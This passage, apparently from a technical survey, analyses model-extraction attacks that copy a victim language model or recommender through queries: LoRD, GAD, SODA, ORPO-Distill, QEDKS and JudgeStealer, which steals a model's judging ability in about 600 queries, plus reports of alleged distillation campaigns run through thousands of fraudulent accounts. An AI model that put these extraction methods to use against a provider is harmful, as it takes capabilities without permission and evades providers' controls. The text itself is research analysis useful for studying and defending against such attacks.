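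How much this matters depends on how often the copy writes a good response. Suppose it does so 30% of the time, and the victim always recognises a good response but chooses at random between two of equal quality. Both responses are poor in 49% of pairs, both are good in 9%, and 42% contain one of each. The positive response is then good 51% of the time and the negative only 9%. The pairs of poor responses add noise, but on average training still improves the copy. If the copy writes a good response only 1% of the time, about 98% of pairs contain two poor ones and the verdicts are almost useless. The diagnosis is therefore an objection to verdicts only when the copy rarely writes a good response.

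It also doesn't explain why 256 verdicts did more harm than 16. LoRD itself failed to converge when Liang and colleagues removed its regularisation term, although its labels didn't come from verdicts. In both cases, the copy was trained on pairs of its own responses, with little or nothing to tie it to the victim's answers or to a reference model. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause. Liang and colleagues did not test this, which would require training on the same verdicts with a reference model or an added likelihood term.

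The verdicts were unreliable. GPT-3.5 gave a usable reply to 255 of 256 queries but picked the first translation only 84 times (33%). The order of the translations was random, so a judge without position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears, would have picked the first about half the time. A fair coin flipped 255 times would split this unevenly less than once in a million attempts.

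As a simple model, suppose the victim picks the second response regardless of quality in a fraction $b$ of cases and otherwise judges perfectly. It then picks the first response with probability $(1-b)/2$, so a 33% rate of picking the first response implies that $b$ is about 0.34. Half of the choices made regardless of quality are right by chance, which leaves about 17% of the labels wrong. Each verdict carries about 0.45 bits of information, compared with one bit from a perfect judge.

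Errors at that rate would weaken the average push towards better responses by about a third but wouldn't reverse it, so position bias alone probably didn't cause the breakdown. A copier can reduce the bias by asking about each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts, but this doubles the number of queries.

### Teachers whose judgements helped

By the time Liang and colleagues published this test, developers had already trained successful models on a stronger model's judgements. One was Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that Hugging Face released in 2023. Hugging Face first trained it on a teacher model's written answers with plain likelihood training, then used DPO on a dataset in which GPT-4 had graded four responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response served as the positive example and one of the other three as the negative. The DPO stage improved the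 model, but skipping the likelihood stage made the results much worse.

Zephyr's pairs also avoided the problem of two poor answers because the four responses came from a mix of models, some much stronger than Zephyr. The best of the four was therefore usually a good example. Tuna, another 2023 method, came closer to direct prompting because GPT-4 ranked responses that the student had written. But that student had already trained on a teacher's answers, and Tuna's loss included a likelihood term as well as the ranking term.

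Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher's judgements. OVD (On-policy Verbal Distillation) has the teacher score the student's responses in words instead of supplying token probabilities. ROPD uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. Rubrics can take less work than verdicts, because another model can apply a written rubric to any number of responses.

These methods show that a student can learn from judgements when it already writes reasonable responses or also learns from good examples. They don't contradict the failure at 256 queries, because Liang and colleagues gave the copy neither written answers nor a reference model. Zephyr and Tuna also used far more data than 256 verdicts, so their results give little evidence about which kind of query is more useful when only a few are possible.

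GPT-3.5 is also an older model. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to judge the same responses by scoring them, comparing them in pairs and ranking them. The order implied by the scores matched the pairwise verdicts 88.7% of the time on average. Within the Qwen3 family, agreement rose steadily with model size. This agreement doesn't show that the judgments were accurate, but a judge that chose by position in a third of its comparisons would be unlikely to agree this well with its own scores.

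### JudgeStealer: copying the judge itself

A copier who wants unlimited judgements can copy the victim's ability to judge and then stop querying. Sun and colleagues built JudgeStealer for this purpose in August 2026. It asks the victim only for scores and converts them into other kinds of training data:

1. The copier collects prompts with three responses each, written by models drawn from a pool of 25.
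2. The victim scores each response from 1 to 10, in a separate query.
3. The copy learns to predict these scores. After each batch, the copier uses the updated copy to choose which prompts to send next.
4. The copier turns the scores into pairwise verdicts and rankings, and the copy trains on each in turn.
5. The copy trains on scores, verdicts and rankings together, so that it doesn't forget how to score.

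Suppose the victim gives responses A, B and C scores of 8, 6 and 6. The copier can infer the pairwise results (A beats B, A beats C, and B and C tie) and the ranking (A first, B and C joint second). The copier can't recover the scores from the ranking, because scores of 10, 2 and 2 would produce the same ranking. Three scores carry up to 10 bits, while a ranking of three responses with ties allowed has 13 possible outcomes and carries at most 3.7 bits.

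JudgeStealer trains the copy only with likelihood losses. The copy learns to write the ranking as its answer, whereas contrastive methods use a loss that compares the probabilities of two responses. The targets for the scores are slightly blurred. If the victim gives a 7, some of the target probability goes to 6 and 8, so the loss penalizes a near miss less than a score that is far off.

The victims included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the main copies had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The best results came from copying DeepSeek V4 Pro into a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On prompts from the public GPT4All collection, the copy agreed with the victim on 87.0% of pairs and 71.7% of complete rankings. Its scores were within one point of the victim's 73.3% of the time, which is the headline figure for scoring, and identical 54.0% of the time.

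GPT-5.4 was harder to copy. Sun and colleagues used it to test whether converting scores is better than asking directly for verdicts or rankings, with 600 queries in each case. The table gives the percentage of pairs and of complete rankings on which the copy agreed with GPT-5.4, for prompts from GPT4All and from Alpaca, another public dataset. The last row comes from a separate ablation of JudgeStealer's prompt selection.

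| What the copier requested | Alpaca, pairs | Alpaca, rankings | GPT4All, pairs | GPT4All, rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, without conversion | 17.1 | 23.5 | 44.6 | 18.0 |
| Pairwise verdicts | 83.2 | 37.4 | 75.3 | 34.2 |
| Rankings | 63.7 | 69.6 | 64.7 | 63.3 |
| Scores, with conversion (JudgeStealer) | 77.1 | 63.4 | 78.3 | 63.5 |
| JudgeStealer with random prompts | 75.8 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 63.4 |

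Only JudgeStealer does well on both tasks, but a copier interested in one task may do better by querying for it directly. On Alpaca, pairwise queries beat converted scores by 6.1 points on pairs, and ranking queries beat them by 6.2 points on rankings. JudgeStealer leads on GPT4All pairs, but it also uses carefully chosen prompts, while the single-task versions use random ones. With random prompts, JudgeStealer does worse than direct pairwise queries on both datasets.

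This is probably because converted data cover fewer prompts. If each score counts as one query, 600 queries can score three responses to each of 200 prompts, which gives 600 pairs, whereas 600 pairwise queries can cover 600 prompts. The first row also exaggerates the need for conversion. A copy trained only on scores was not trained to compare responses in one step, but the copier could have it score the responses separately and compare the numbers.

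Adding written reasons helped much more than choosing between scores and verdicts. When GPT-5.4 explained its scores, the Qwen3 copy's agreement on Alpaca pairs rose from 77.1% to 87.7%. For a baseline that queried the victim on random examples of all three tasks, agreement rose from 56.3% to 85.2%. This fits the comparison of information per query, because an explanation is a written answer and can show why one response is better. But the copy may also have judged better because it learned to reason before deciding.

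JudgeStealer also looks for prompts that expose position bias in the copy. It has the copy compare two responses in both orders and measures the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities. As printed, the formula compares the probabilities of "the first is better" and "the second is better" without relabelling them after the swap. A biased copy that gives "first" a probability of 0.9 in both orders would therefore score zero, while a consistent copy, whose probability for "first" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 after the swap, would score 1.76. An implementation would need to match each probability to its response to measure bias. Leaving out all the bias signals, which also cover a preference for longer responses, changed agreement on pairs by at most half a point.

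A copied judge could supply positives and negatives for training another model without more queries to the victim, which would answer Liang and colleagues' objection about cost. Extracting the judge took about 66 minutes and 600 queries. Sun and colleagues measured the copy's agreement with the victim, but did not measure how well a model trained on the copied judgements would perform. A frozen judge that disagrees with the victim on more than a fifth of pairs could be easy to exploit, as the frozen scoring model was in the GAD experiments. A larger copy would reduce this risk, since one with 32 billion parameters agreed with the victim on about 91% of Alpaca pairs.

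### Recommender systems already return rankings

A recommender system returns a ranking as its normal output, whereas a chat model has to be asked for one. In *LLM4MEA*, Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) copied systems that take a user's history and return the 100 items they rank highest, without scores. For a catalogue of 54,542 beauty products, such a list could carry up to about 1,570 bits of information. About 525 of those bits come from the order of the 100 items, and the rest from the choice of items.

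Let $s_1,\dots,s_k$ be the copy's scores for the items in the victim's order, and let $s^-_1,\dots,s^-_k$ be its scores for items drawn at random from the catalogue. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\,s_{i+1}-s_i+\lambda_1)+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\,s^-_i-s_i+\lambda_2).$$

The first part enforces the order within the list by requiring each item to score at least $\lambda_1$ above the next. The second separates the list from the rest of the catalogue by requiring each listed item to score at least $\lambda_2$ above a random item.

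Suppose the victim lists three items, the copy scores them 2.0, 2.3 and 1.0, and both margins are 0.5. The first two are in the wrong order and contribute 0.8, while the second and third are far enough apart to contribute 0. The first part of the loss is the average of these, 0.4. If the random items score 0.2, 1.4 and 0.9, only the last is too close to its listed item. It contributes 0.4, so the second part, averaged over the three items, is 0.13 and the whole loss is 0.53.

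The negatives are more reliable here than in the usual pairing for chat models, where the copier treats the victim's answer as better than the copy's even though the victim never compared the two. In this case, the victim ranked every item missing from the list below every item on it. A random draw can occasionally pick an item that is on the list, but with 100 items out of 54,542 this happens in about one draw in 500.

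The copier also needs realistic user histories to send. In LLM4MEA, a language model plays a user, choosing items from the recommendations and adding them to its history. GPT-4o-mini, which played the user in the main experiments, had its own position bias, making 70% of its choices from the first 30 positions when offered 100 unrelated products. GPT-3.5 had favoured the later of two translations, so a copier correcting for position bias can't assume that it always runs in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the list before showing it to the model. When the copier had no real user data, this improved agreement on the top recommendation by an average of 5%.

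With 5,000 histories from a simulated user and no real user data, the copy of one beauty recommender shared 63.9% of its top ten items with the victim. An earlier method that chose recommended items at random reached 32.1%. Using completely random histories gave 62.6%, so the simulated user added little in this case. Longer lists made the victim easier to copy, as expected from the information count.

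### What companies report

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of, among other things, giving its Claude model grading tasks based on rubrics and so using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) alleges that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, extracted Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

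Anthropic attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It lists grading only for DeepSeek, alongside reasoning tasks and requests for politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions, and doesn't say how many exchanges involved grading. Anthropic says it has high confidence in the attributions, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It doesn't describe how DeepSeek used the grades, so its statement is not evidence that a contrastive method produced any particular model.

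*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a commentary in the Interconnects newsletter, calls the extent of DeepSeek's use "quite small". The 150,000 exchanges are few for training a general language model, but they could be plenty for copying a judge, since JudgeStealer used 600 queries. The volume of traffic is therefore a poor guide to how useful the grades were.

Asianet Newsable reported that none of the three companies had officially countered the claims. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang covered the accusation for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026,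 *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that the allegations were meant to hold back China's progress.

The dispute then moved to governments, with China's Ministry of Commerce denying US accusations that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a summary by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

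On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. The next day, the ministry called the allegations groundless and said they lacked a legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. That defends the technique in general but doesn't address the specific claim about grading. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* adds that Anthropic has now attributed campaigns to seven laboratories in China, and that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to the country's AI sector.

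## Which prompts, answers and negatives to sample

A copier can choose prompts separately from the training objective. Liu and colleagues gave SeqKD, LoRD, SODA and GAD the same prompts and stored answers at each query budget, so any difference between those four comes from the training. Their benchmark also includes Model Leeching and QEDKS, which construct their own prompts. If either does well, the prompts may be the reason, and a copier could use the same prompts with a contrastive objective.

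### Prompts

LoRD doesn't try to improve its prompts. In theory, a prompt is worth sending if the victim and the copy would answer it differently, because a pair of identical responses produces no gradient. The copier can't check this without using up a query, so selection methods rely on indirect signs.

MeaeQ, the method of Dai and colleagues, copies classifiers. It starts with sentences from Wikipedia and keeps those that fit a short description of the victim's task, such as "This is a movie review." A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another makes this decision. MeaeQ then groups the remaining sentences into as many clusters as there are queries and sends the most central sentence of each, so that the prompts don't repeat one another. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the victim:

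| Task and number of queries | Random sentences | Sentences the copy was least sure of | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Hate speech, 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| Film reviews, 120 | 53.4% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| News topics, 360 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |

With 191 random Wikipedia sentences, the copy agreed with the hate-speech detector 45.2% of the time in each of the ten runs. It had probably learned to give every text the same label. Wikipedia contains little hate speech, and with random sampling one label could outnumber the other by 30 to 1. Chat models don't answer with one of two labels, so this failure doesn't apply to them, but irrelevant prompts still waste queries.

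QEDKS is for copying a chat model's knowledge of a specialist field. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present it in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, and they assume that the copier has no material from the field to start with. The method works as follows:

1. A few general prompts lead the victim to name the main concepts of its field.
2. Templates turn each concept into four questions, about its definition, its types, its function and the larger whole it belongs to.
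3. The copy answers the waiting questions, and the copier sends the victim the one on which the copy seems least certain.
4. If the two answers differ too much in meaning, the copier asks the victim to explain the copy's mistake. If the victim's answer covers several topics, the copier asks a follow-up question about each.

Every few rounds, the copier also moves a question from the least-covered topic to the front of the queue. When Liu and colleagues ran QEDKS with 1,000 queries, it expanded three starting prompts into 498 template questions and 499 follow-ups.

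The measure of uncertainty in the third step is the perplexity of the copy's own answer:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})\right).$$

A perplexity of 4 means the copy gave its tokens a typical probability of one in four. Perplexity is also high when a question has many equally good wordings, so it doesn't measure ignorance directly, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

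With 500 QEDKS queries, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 49.0% to 62.0% on medical exam questions. Ordinary medical questions from a public dataset, sent in the style of Model Leeching, raised it to 58.1%, so about 70% of the gain required only questions about the right field. On a test about central-bank statements, the model improved from 41.0% to 48.5% with ordinary finance questions and to 54.0% with QEDKS. On a task about chemicals and proteins, it scored 44.7% with ordinary questions and 43.1% with QEDKS.

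Removing uncertainty-based prompt selection lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the medical exam but only 0.1 on the central-bank test. Removing the follow-up questions lowered it by 2.9 and 1.8 points, respectively. With 30% of the queries, the copy scored 59.5% on the medical exam. This beat Model Leeching at its full budget but not EvoKD, which also selects by uncertainty and reached 60.5% with all its queries, although Li and colleagues write that the copy beat both.

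MeaeQ and QEDKS train the copy in the ordinary way on the victim's outputs, so these results don't show how well their prompts would work with a contrastive objective. Choosing prompts on which the copy is uncertain should suit LoRD, which needs two different candidates from the copy. When its uncertainty is low, the copy tends to generate nearly the same response twice.

### The victim's answers

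The copier may be able to choose how the victim picks its tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gets the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the victim's probabilities.

Greedy answers don't show the copier how likely the victim's other answers were. The victim in the earlier example answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. With greedy decoding it always answers "yes", so the copier can't distinguish it from a victim that is certain. With sampling, about thirty out of a hundred similar prompts would get a "no", so the copier can learn about the 30% even from one answer per prompt, as long as there are many similar prompts.

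Liang and colleagues point out that plain likelihood training treats each of the victim's tokens as a target with probability 1. Let $\mathbf{1}_y$ be such a target, with 1 for the answer $y$ and 0 for every other answer. Averaged over sampled answers, the targets add up to the victim's distribution $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tau}\left[\mathbf{1}_y\right]=\tau.$$

Greedy answers to the same prompt are identical, so collecting more of them doesn't help. Contrastive objectives have the same problem. The density-ratio theorem gives "no" a score of $\log(\tau/q)$, which is minus infinity if "no" never appears among the positives.

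Intermediate settings distort the distribution less. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them, so 70% and 30% become 84% and 16%.

The distortion from greedy decoding hurts fidelity, but it can help a copier who wants capability. If "yes" is correct, greedy answers teach the copy to be right every time, while a faithful copy would be wrong 30% of the time.

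Sampling several answers to the same prompt shows directly how much the victim's answers vary. Singh, Vaddina and Birru (2025) tested this in *ORPO-Distill* on multiple-choice and mathematics questions, using as the victim a 7-billion-parameter InternLM model that explained its reasoning before answering. They sampled eight explanations per question at a temperature of 0.8, discarded near-duplicates, and trained the copies on those that led to the correct answer. Average accuracy on five tests was 37.6% for a 1.1-billion-parameter copy, up from 34.3% when trained on one explanation per question, and 48.7% for a 1.8-billion-parameter copy, up from 44.3%. A 13-point improvement on one test accounted for more than half of the larger copy's gain.

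The comparison doesn't show how best to use a fixed query budget. Eight explanations take eight queries, which the copier could have used for eight different questions. New questions would probably be better when the budget is small, because their answers reveal the victim's behaviour on more subjects and still reflect its variation on average.

### Where the negatives come from

Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that the negative response should come from the copy itself, because the copy almost never produces other bad text. Suppose the copy gives a particular wrong answer 10% of the time and a particular garbled answer once in a billion times. Cutting either probability tenfold widens the log-probability gap between the better and worse responses by about 2.3. For the wrong answer, the cut frees nine percentage points of probability for better responses, but for the garbled answer it frees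 almost none.

They tested the argument by running SODA with negatives from three sources. The table gives their GPT-4o scores on the LMSYS prompts:

| Source of the negatives | Qwen2.5, 3B | Llama-3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| The untouched copy | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| The other of the two models | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |

The second row is the fairer test, because it replaces the copy's answers with those of another ordinary chat model of the same size. The copy's own answers do better by about a point. The GPT-4o-mini answers differ in quality as well as source, because Chen, Wang and colleagues cut them short and sampled at a high temperature. A copy can learn to avoid truncated text without improving in any other way.

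The source of the negatives made a much bigger difference in ORPO-Distill, which trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

The first term is plain likelihood training on the victim's answer, and the second contrasts that answer with the negative, without a reference model. The probability of a whole response is so small that it almost equals the odds, so the second term is practically a logistic loss on the difference in log-probability between the two answers. Singh and colleagues set $\lambda=1$, ten times the value they say suits a slight nudge towards human preferences.

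Every negative in ORPO-Distill is an explanation that leads to a wrong answer. The 1.8-billion-parameter copy scored 41.7% on medical questions and 45.9% on science questions when the victim wrote these explanations, and 49.3% and 56.5% when the copy wrote them itself. Plain likelihood training on the victim's correct explanations gave 40.6% and 42.2%, so most of the benefit of the contrast depended on using the copy's own mistakes.

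Likelihood displacement may have contributed to the difference. When the victim model writes both responses, they share its style and vocabulary, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other.

Because these pairs depend on known answers, ORPO-Distill avoids the main risk of the usual pairing, which is treating a correct answer from the copy as the worse one. The answer key also lets the copy learn things that the victim gets wrong. This helps explain how the 1.8-billion-parameter copy eventually scored 59.3% on the science questions, compared with the victim's 56.4%. A copier without an answer key would need another way to check responses, such as running the code they contain.

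### Old negatives and new ones

Replacing the negatives with newer responses from the copy during training made SODA worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues' own argument would seem to favour replacing them, since the copy's early responses become less typical of what it writes as it improves. The Qwen copy scored 49.2 with the original negatives, 48.5 with new ones sampled after 100 training steps, and 47.8 with new ones sampled after 200. The Llama copy scored 49.1, 48.1 and 47.4 respectively.

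After resampling at step 200, both copies scored within 0.3 points of the published results for plain likelihood training, so the new negatives seem to have undone most of the gain from the contrast. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain that an improved copy's responses are no longer clearly worse than the victim's, which weakens the contrast. But a weaker contrast should only slow the improvement. Likelihood displacement fits this pattern better, since it is worse when the two responses are similar. DPO also lowers the probability of every negative, including the good responses that an improved copy writes more often.

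Singh and colleagues compared old and new negatives over five passes through the data. Old negatives came from the untouched copy, and new ones from the copy as it was after the latest pass. In a mixed version, each batch had an equal chance of using either source. The table gives average accuracy on the five tests:

| Training | 1.1B copy | 1.8B copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood, several explanations | 37.6% | 48.7% |
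| Contrast with new negatives | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| Contrast with old negatives | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Contrast with a mixture | 43.2% | 55.8% |

Old negatives beat new ones, and the mixture beat both, for every copy on every test. Singh and colleagues think that the new negatives are better written but too alike, and that the old ones restore variety. This differs from the explanation for SODA, because here the negatives always contain a wrong answer, however good the copy has become. Both explanations could hold, since new negatives can be both less varied and closer to the positives. SODA's experiment didn't include a mixture, so it doesn't show whether one would have helped there too.

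### A pool of recent negatives

In GAD, the negatives train the discriminator, and the copy learns only from the discriminator's scores. The copier can therefore reuse old responses without training the copy on them. Ma and colleagues tested this in September 2026.

Ordinary GAD trains the discriminator only on the copy's latest responses. If the copy temporarily stops making some mistake, the discriminator no longer trains on examples of it and may stop penalising it. Ma and colleagues keep a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the victim's answer and one of the copy's responses. Once the pool has filled, half of each batch of 256 comparisons comes from this pool and half is new. The old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator does no extra training. The copy's updates still use only new responses.

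The pool changes the best scores because it changes the negatives. If $h$ is the distribution of the responses in the pool and $\rho$ its share of the batch, the negatives follow

$$q(y\mid x)=(1-\rho)\,P_\theta(y\mid x)+\rho\,h(y\mid x).$$

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with the same numbers as the earlier DPO example, in which the victim writes A and B 80% and 20% of the time and the copy 20% and 80%. With only new negatives, the best gap between their scores is again 2.77. If the copy's recent versions wrote each half of the time, mixing them in equally changes the negatives to 35% and 65%, and the gap falls to

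$$\log\frac{0.8/0.35}{0.2/0.65}\approx2.01.$$

The discriminator still prefers A but reacts less to the copy's latest state.

In this example, however, the smaller gap wouldn't change the copy's training. GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, so in a group of two A's and six B's, each A has an advantage of 1.73 whether the gap is 2.77 or 2.01. The pool can affect the copy only when it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which takes at least three kinds of response.

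Suppose the possible responses to a prompt are a correct answer, an invented fact and a refusal, and the copy has just switched from inventing facts to refusing:

| | Correct answer | Invented fact | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Current copy | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Pool | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Best score, new negatives only | 0.59 | 1.61 | −2.28 |
| Best score, half from the pool | 0.59 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

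Without the pool, the invented fact gets the highest score, because the copy now writes it less often than the victim does. With the pool, it scores well below the correct answer. The scores without the pool are right for matching the victim exactly, since the victim invents facts 5% of the time. But training on them could make the copy invent facts more often again.

The pool therefore trades accuracy for stability. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool brings the learned scores closer to the ideal ones on average if it reduces the scores' variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces. They assume this condition and don't measure whether it holds in practice.

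Their experiments used GPT-5 Chat as the victim and two copies, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. They trained each copy three times with GAD and three times with the pool. The runs formed pairs that shared a random seed, a warmed-up starting point and the order of the data. Three judge models then scored the responses on four sets of prompts, with 50 again meaning parity with a reference answer. The averages were:

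| Judge | Qwen copy, GAD | Qwen copy, with pool | Llama copy, GAD | Llama copy, with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 48.7 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 42.6 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 45.1 | 47.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The average gains range from 1.0 to 2.0 points. The pool did better in all 24 combinations of copy, judge and prompt set, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. These results are not independent, because the judges scored the same responses, as Ma and colleagues note. The evidence comes from six pairs of training runs, which is more repetition than was reported for the SODA and ORPO-Distill comparisons.

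The discriminator also became steadier. Its accuracy on new responses fell below 50% once, compared with six times in the GAD run described earlier. It never fell below 46%. The two final discriminators still ranked responses similarly. When they scored the same responses to 128 new prompts, their rank correlation within each group averaged 0.80.

The pool of old responses in this study covers only the latest 16 of 748 updates, whereas SODA and ORPO-Distill go back to the untouched copy. Ma and colleagues describe other ways of drawing from the pool but give no scores for them or for other pool sizes, so a pool covering more updates might work better or worse.

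GAD can learn from new responses without the damage seen in SODA because it compares them with one another and raises the probability of the better ones. The DPO and ORPO-Distill losses lower the probability of every new response.

### How different the two responses should be

When two responses are nearly identical, most of the contrast cancels out. If they begin with the same ten tokens, those tokens contribute equally to both log-probabilities, and only the text after them affects the gradient. This can be useful when the remaining difference matters, such as "accepted" instead of "rejected". In LoRD, though, the copier labels the candidates by how much their probabilities have changed. Near-identical candidates change by nearly the same amount, so the label is nearly random.

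A higher sampling temperature makes the candidates differ more. Suppose a response has 20 tokens, and at each position the copy chooses between two tokens whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1.0. Two candidates are then identical 9% of the time at a temperature of 0.8, 2% at 1.0 and 0.2% at 1.3. But samples at higher temperatures are less typical of what the copy normally writes, which is also the objection to using another model's bad text.

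Liu and colleagues sampled LoRD's candidates at a temperature of 1.0, Ye and colleagues used 0.8 for GAD, and Chen, Wang and colleagues used 0.7 for SODA's negatives. Liang and colleagues came closest to testing the choice of temperature, in an experiment with GPT-3.5 as the judge, where 1.0 worked best with 16 queries. Their method was unstable, so the result is weak evidence about the best temperature for LoRD.

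The experiments on negatives suggest that a negative should be far from the positive, because similar pairs cause displacement, but close to what the copy writes, because otherwise the training corrects mistakes that the copy doesn't make. The untouched copy's responses meet both conditions at the start. As the copy comes to resemble the victim, its new responses move closer to the positives, and its old responses become less typical of what it writes. This could explain why mixing old and new responses worked best in ORPO-Distill. None of these experiments varied one distance while holding the other fixed, so they don't show how far apart the responses should be.

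### Warm-up

In both SODA and GAD, the warm-up brings the copy closer to the victim before the contrast starts. GAD's warm-up has two halves, one for the copy and one for the discriminator, and Ye and colleagues removed each in turn for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 copy:

| Version | LMSYS prompts | Average of three other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Complete GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No warm-up for the copy | 49.7 | 49.7 |
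| No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Plain likelihood training only | 49.2 | 48.3 |

Ye and colleagues attribute the result in the second row to the initial gap between the two models. Without a warm-up, the copy's responses are so unlike the victim's that the discriminator easily tells them apart, and the copy learns less from the discriminator's scores. The drop was only 0.3 points on the three other sets, so the copy's warm-up seems to matter mainly for prompts like those in the training data.

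Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered performance below that of plain likelihood training. The copy had already learned to imitate the victim, but the discriminator had not yet learned to tell the two apart. The discriminator's early scores were probably close to noise, which GRPO turns into full-sized updates.

LoRD has a cold start but no separate warm-up, so Liu and colleagues started it from the untouched copy in their benchmark. Any lead that SODA or GAD has over LoRD there could therefore come partly from their warm-up.

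### How small the copy can be

LoRD depends more than the other methods on what the copy can already do, because both of its candidates come from the copy. Liang and colleagues tested this by training seven models from OPT, an older open family, to copy GPT-3.5's translations into English. The models ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Below 1 billion, LoRD sometimes scored lower on BERTScore than plain likelihood training. They conclude that 2.7 billion parameters appear to be enough.

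Their results suggest that the threshold depends on the task. Scores rose steadily with size for German but showed no clear rise for Russian below 30 billion parameters. Even the 30-billion-parameter copy did worse on Russian than a 1.3-billion-parameter copy did on German, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the models' limited prior knowledge of Russian. In a separate comparison, Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) made about as good a copy as Llama-3 (8 billion), while an OPT model (6.7 billion) did noticeably worse. How well the copy already performs the task is therefore a better guide than its size.

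Methods that use the victim's answer as the positive should tolerate a weaker copy, since the copy only has to supply the negatives. ORPO-Distill's results with a 1.1-billion-parameter copy support this. The copy's score on the five tests rose from 28.4% to 43.2%, and adding the contrast to likelihood training on the same explanations accounted for 5.6 points of the gain.

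## Results compared with plain likelihood training

The LoRD, GAD and SODA papers each report that their method beats plain likelihood training. In an October 2026 benchmark that ran all three with the same models and prompts, SODA tied with plain likelihood training, while LoRD and GAD did worse. But the benchmark trained the copies very differently from the original studies, so it doesn't simply overturn their results.

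### LoRD with 16 and 64 queries

Liang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B to copy GPT-3.5-turbo on one task at a time, and trained each copy five times. They used 16 queries for translation and 64 for the other tasks. For Finnish-to-English translation, BLEU-4 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.196 with LoRD and 0.173 with plain likelihood training. On PIQA, where the model chooses the more sensible of two ways to do an everyday task, accuracy was 0.785 with LoRD and 0.760 with plain likelihood training.

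The table gives Rouge-L scores, from 0 to 100, for the tasks in which the copy writes text:

| Task | Victim | Copy before training | Plain likelihood | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 60.4 | 34.8 | 52.6 | 53.8 |
| German to English | 65.2 | 35.9 | 57.3 | 58.9 |
| Finnish to English | 55.7 | 32.0 | 44.9 | 48.5 |
| Database queries, WikiSQL | 59.7 | 33.2 | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| Database queries, Spider | 21.8 | 12.7 | 14.3 | 18.8 |
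| Sentences from data, E2E | 51.4 | 35.9 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| Sentences from given words, CommonGen | 36.1 | 21.6 | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| Summaries, TLDR | 18.4 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | 28.2 | 18.8 | 19.3 | 19.1 |
| Summaries, SAMSum | 31.6 | 25.5 | 31.0 | 30.2 |

LoRD leads in the first five rows and trails in the last five. By BLEU-4 it leads in seven, trails in two and ties in one. Liang and colleagues write that LoRD consistently outperforms likelihood training, but also report no statistical difference on summarisation. LoRD's largest lead is 4.5 points on Spider, where the spread across the five runs was only 0.1 points for LoRD and 1.6 for likelihood training. However, Rouge-L measures a database query's overlap with a reference query, and a query with high overlap can still return the wrong data.

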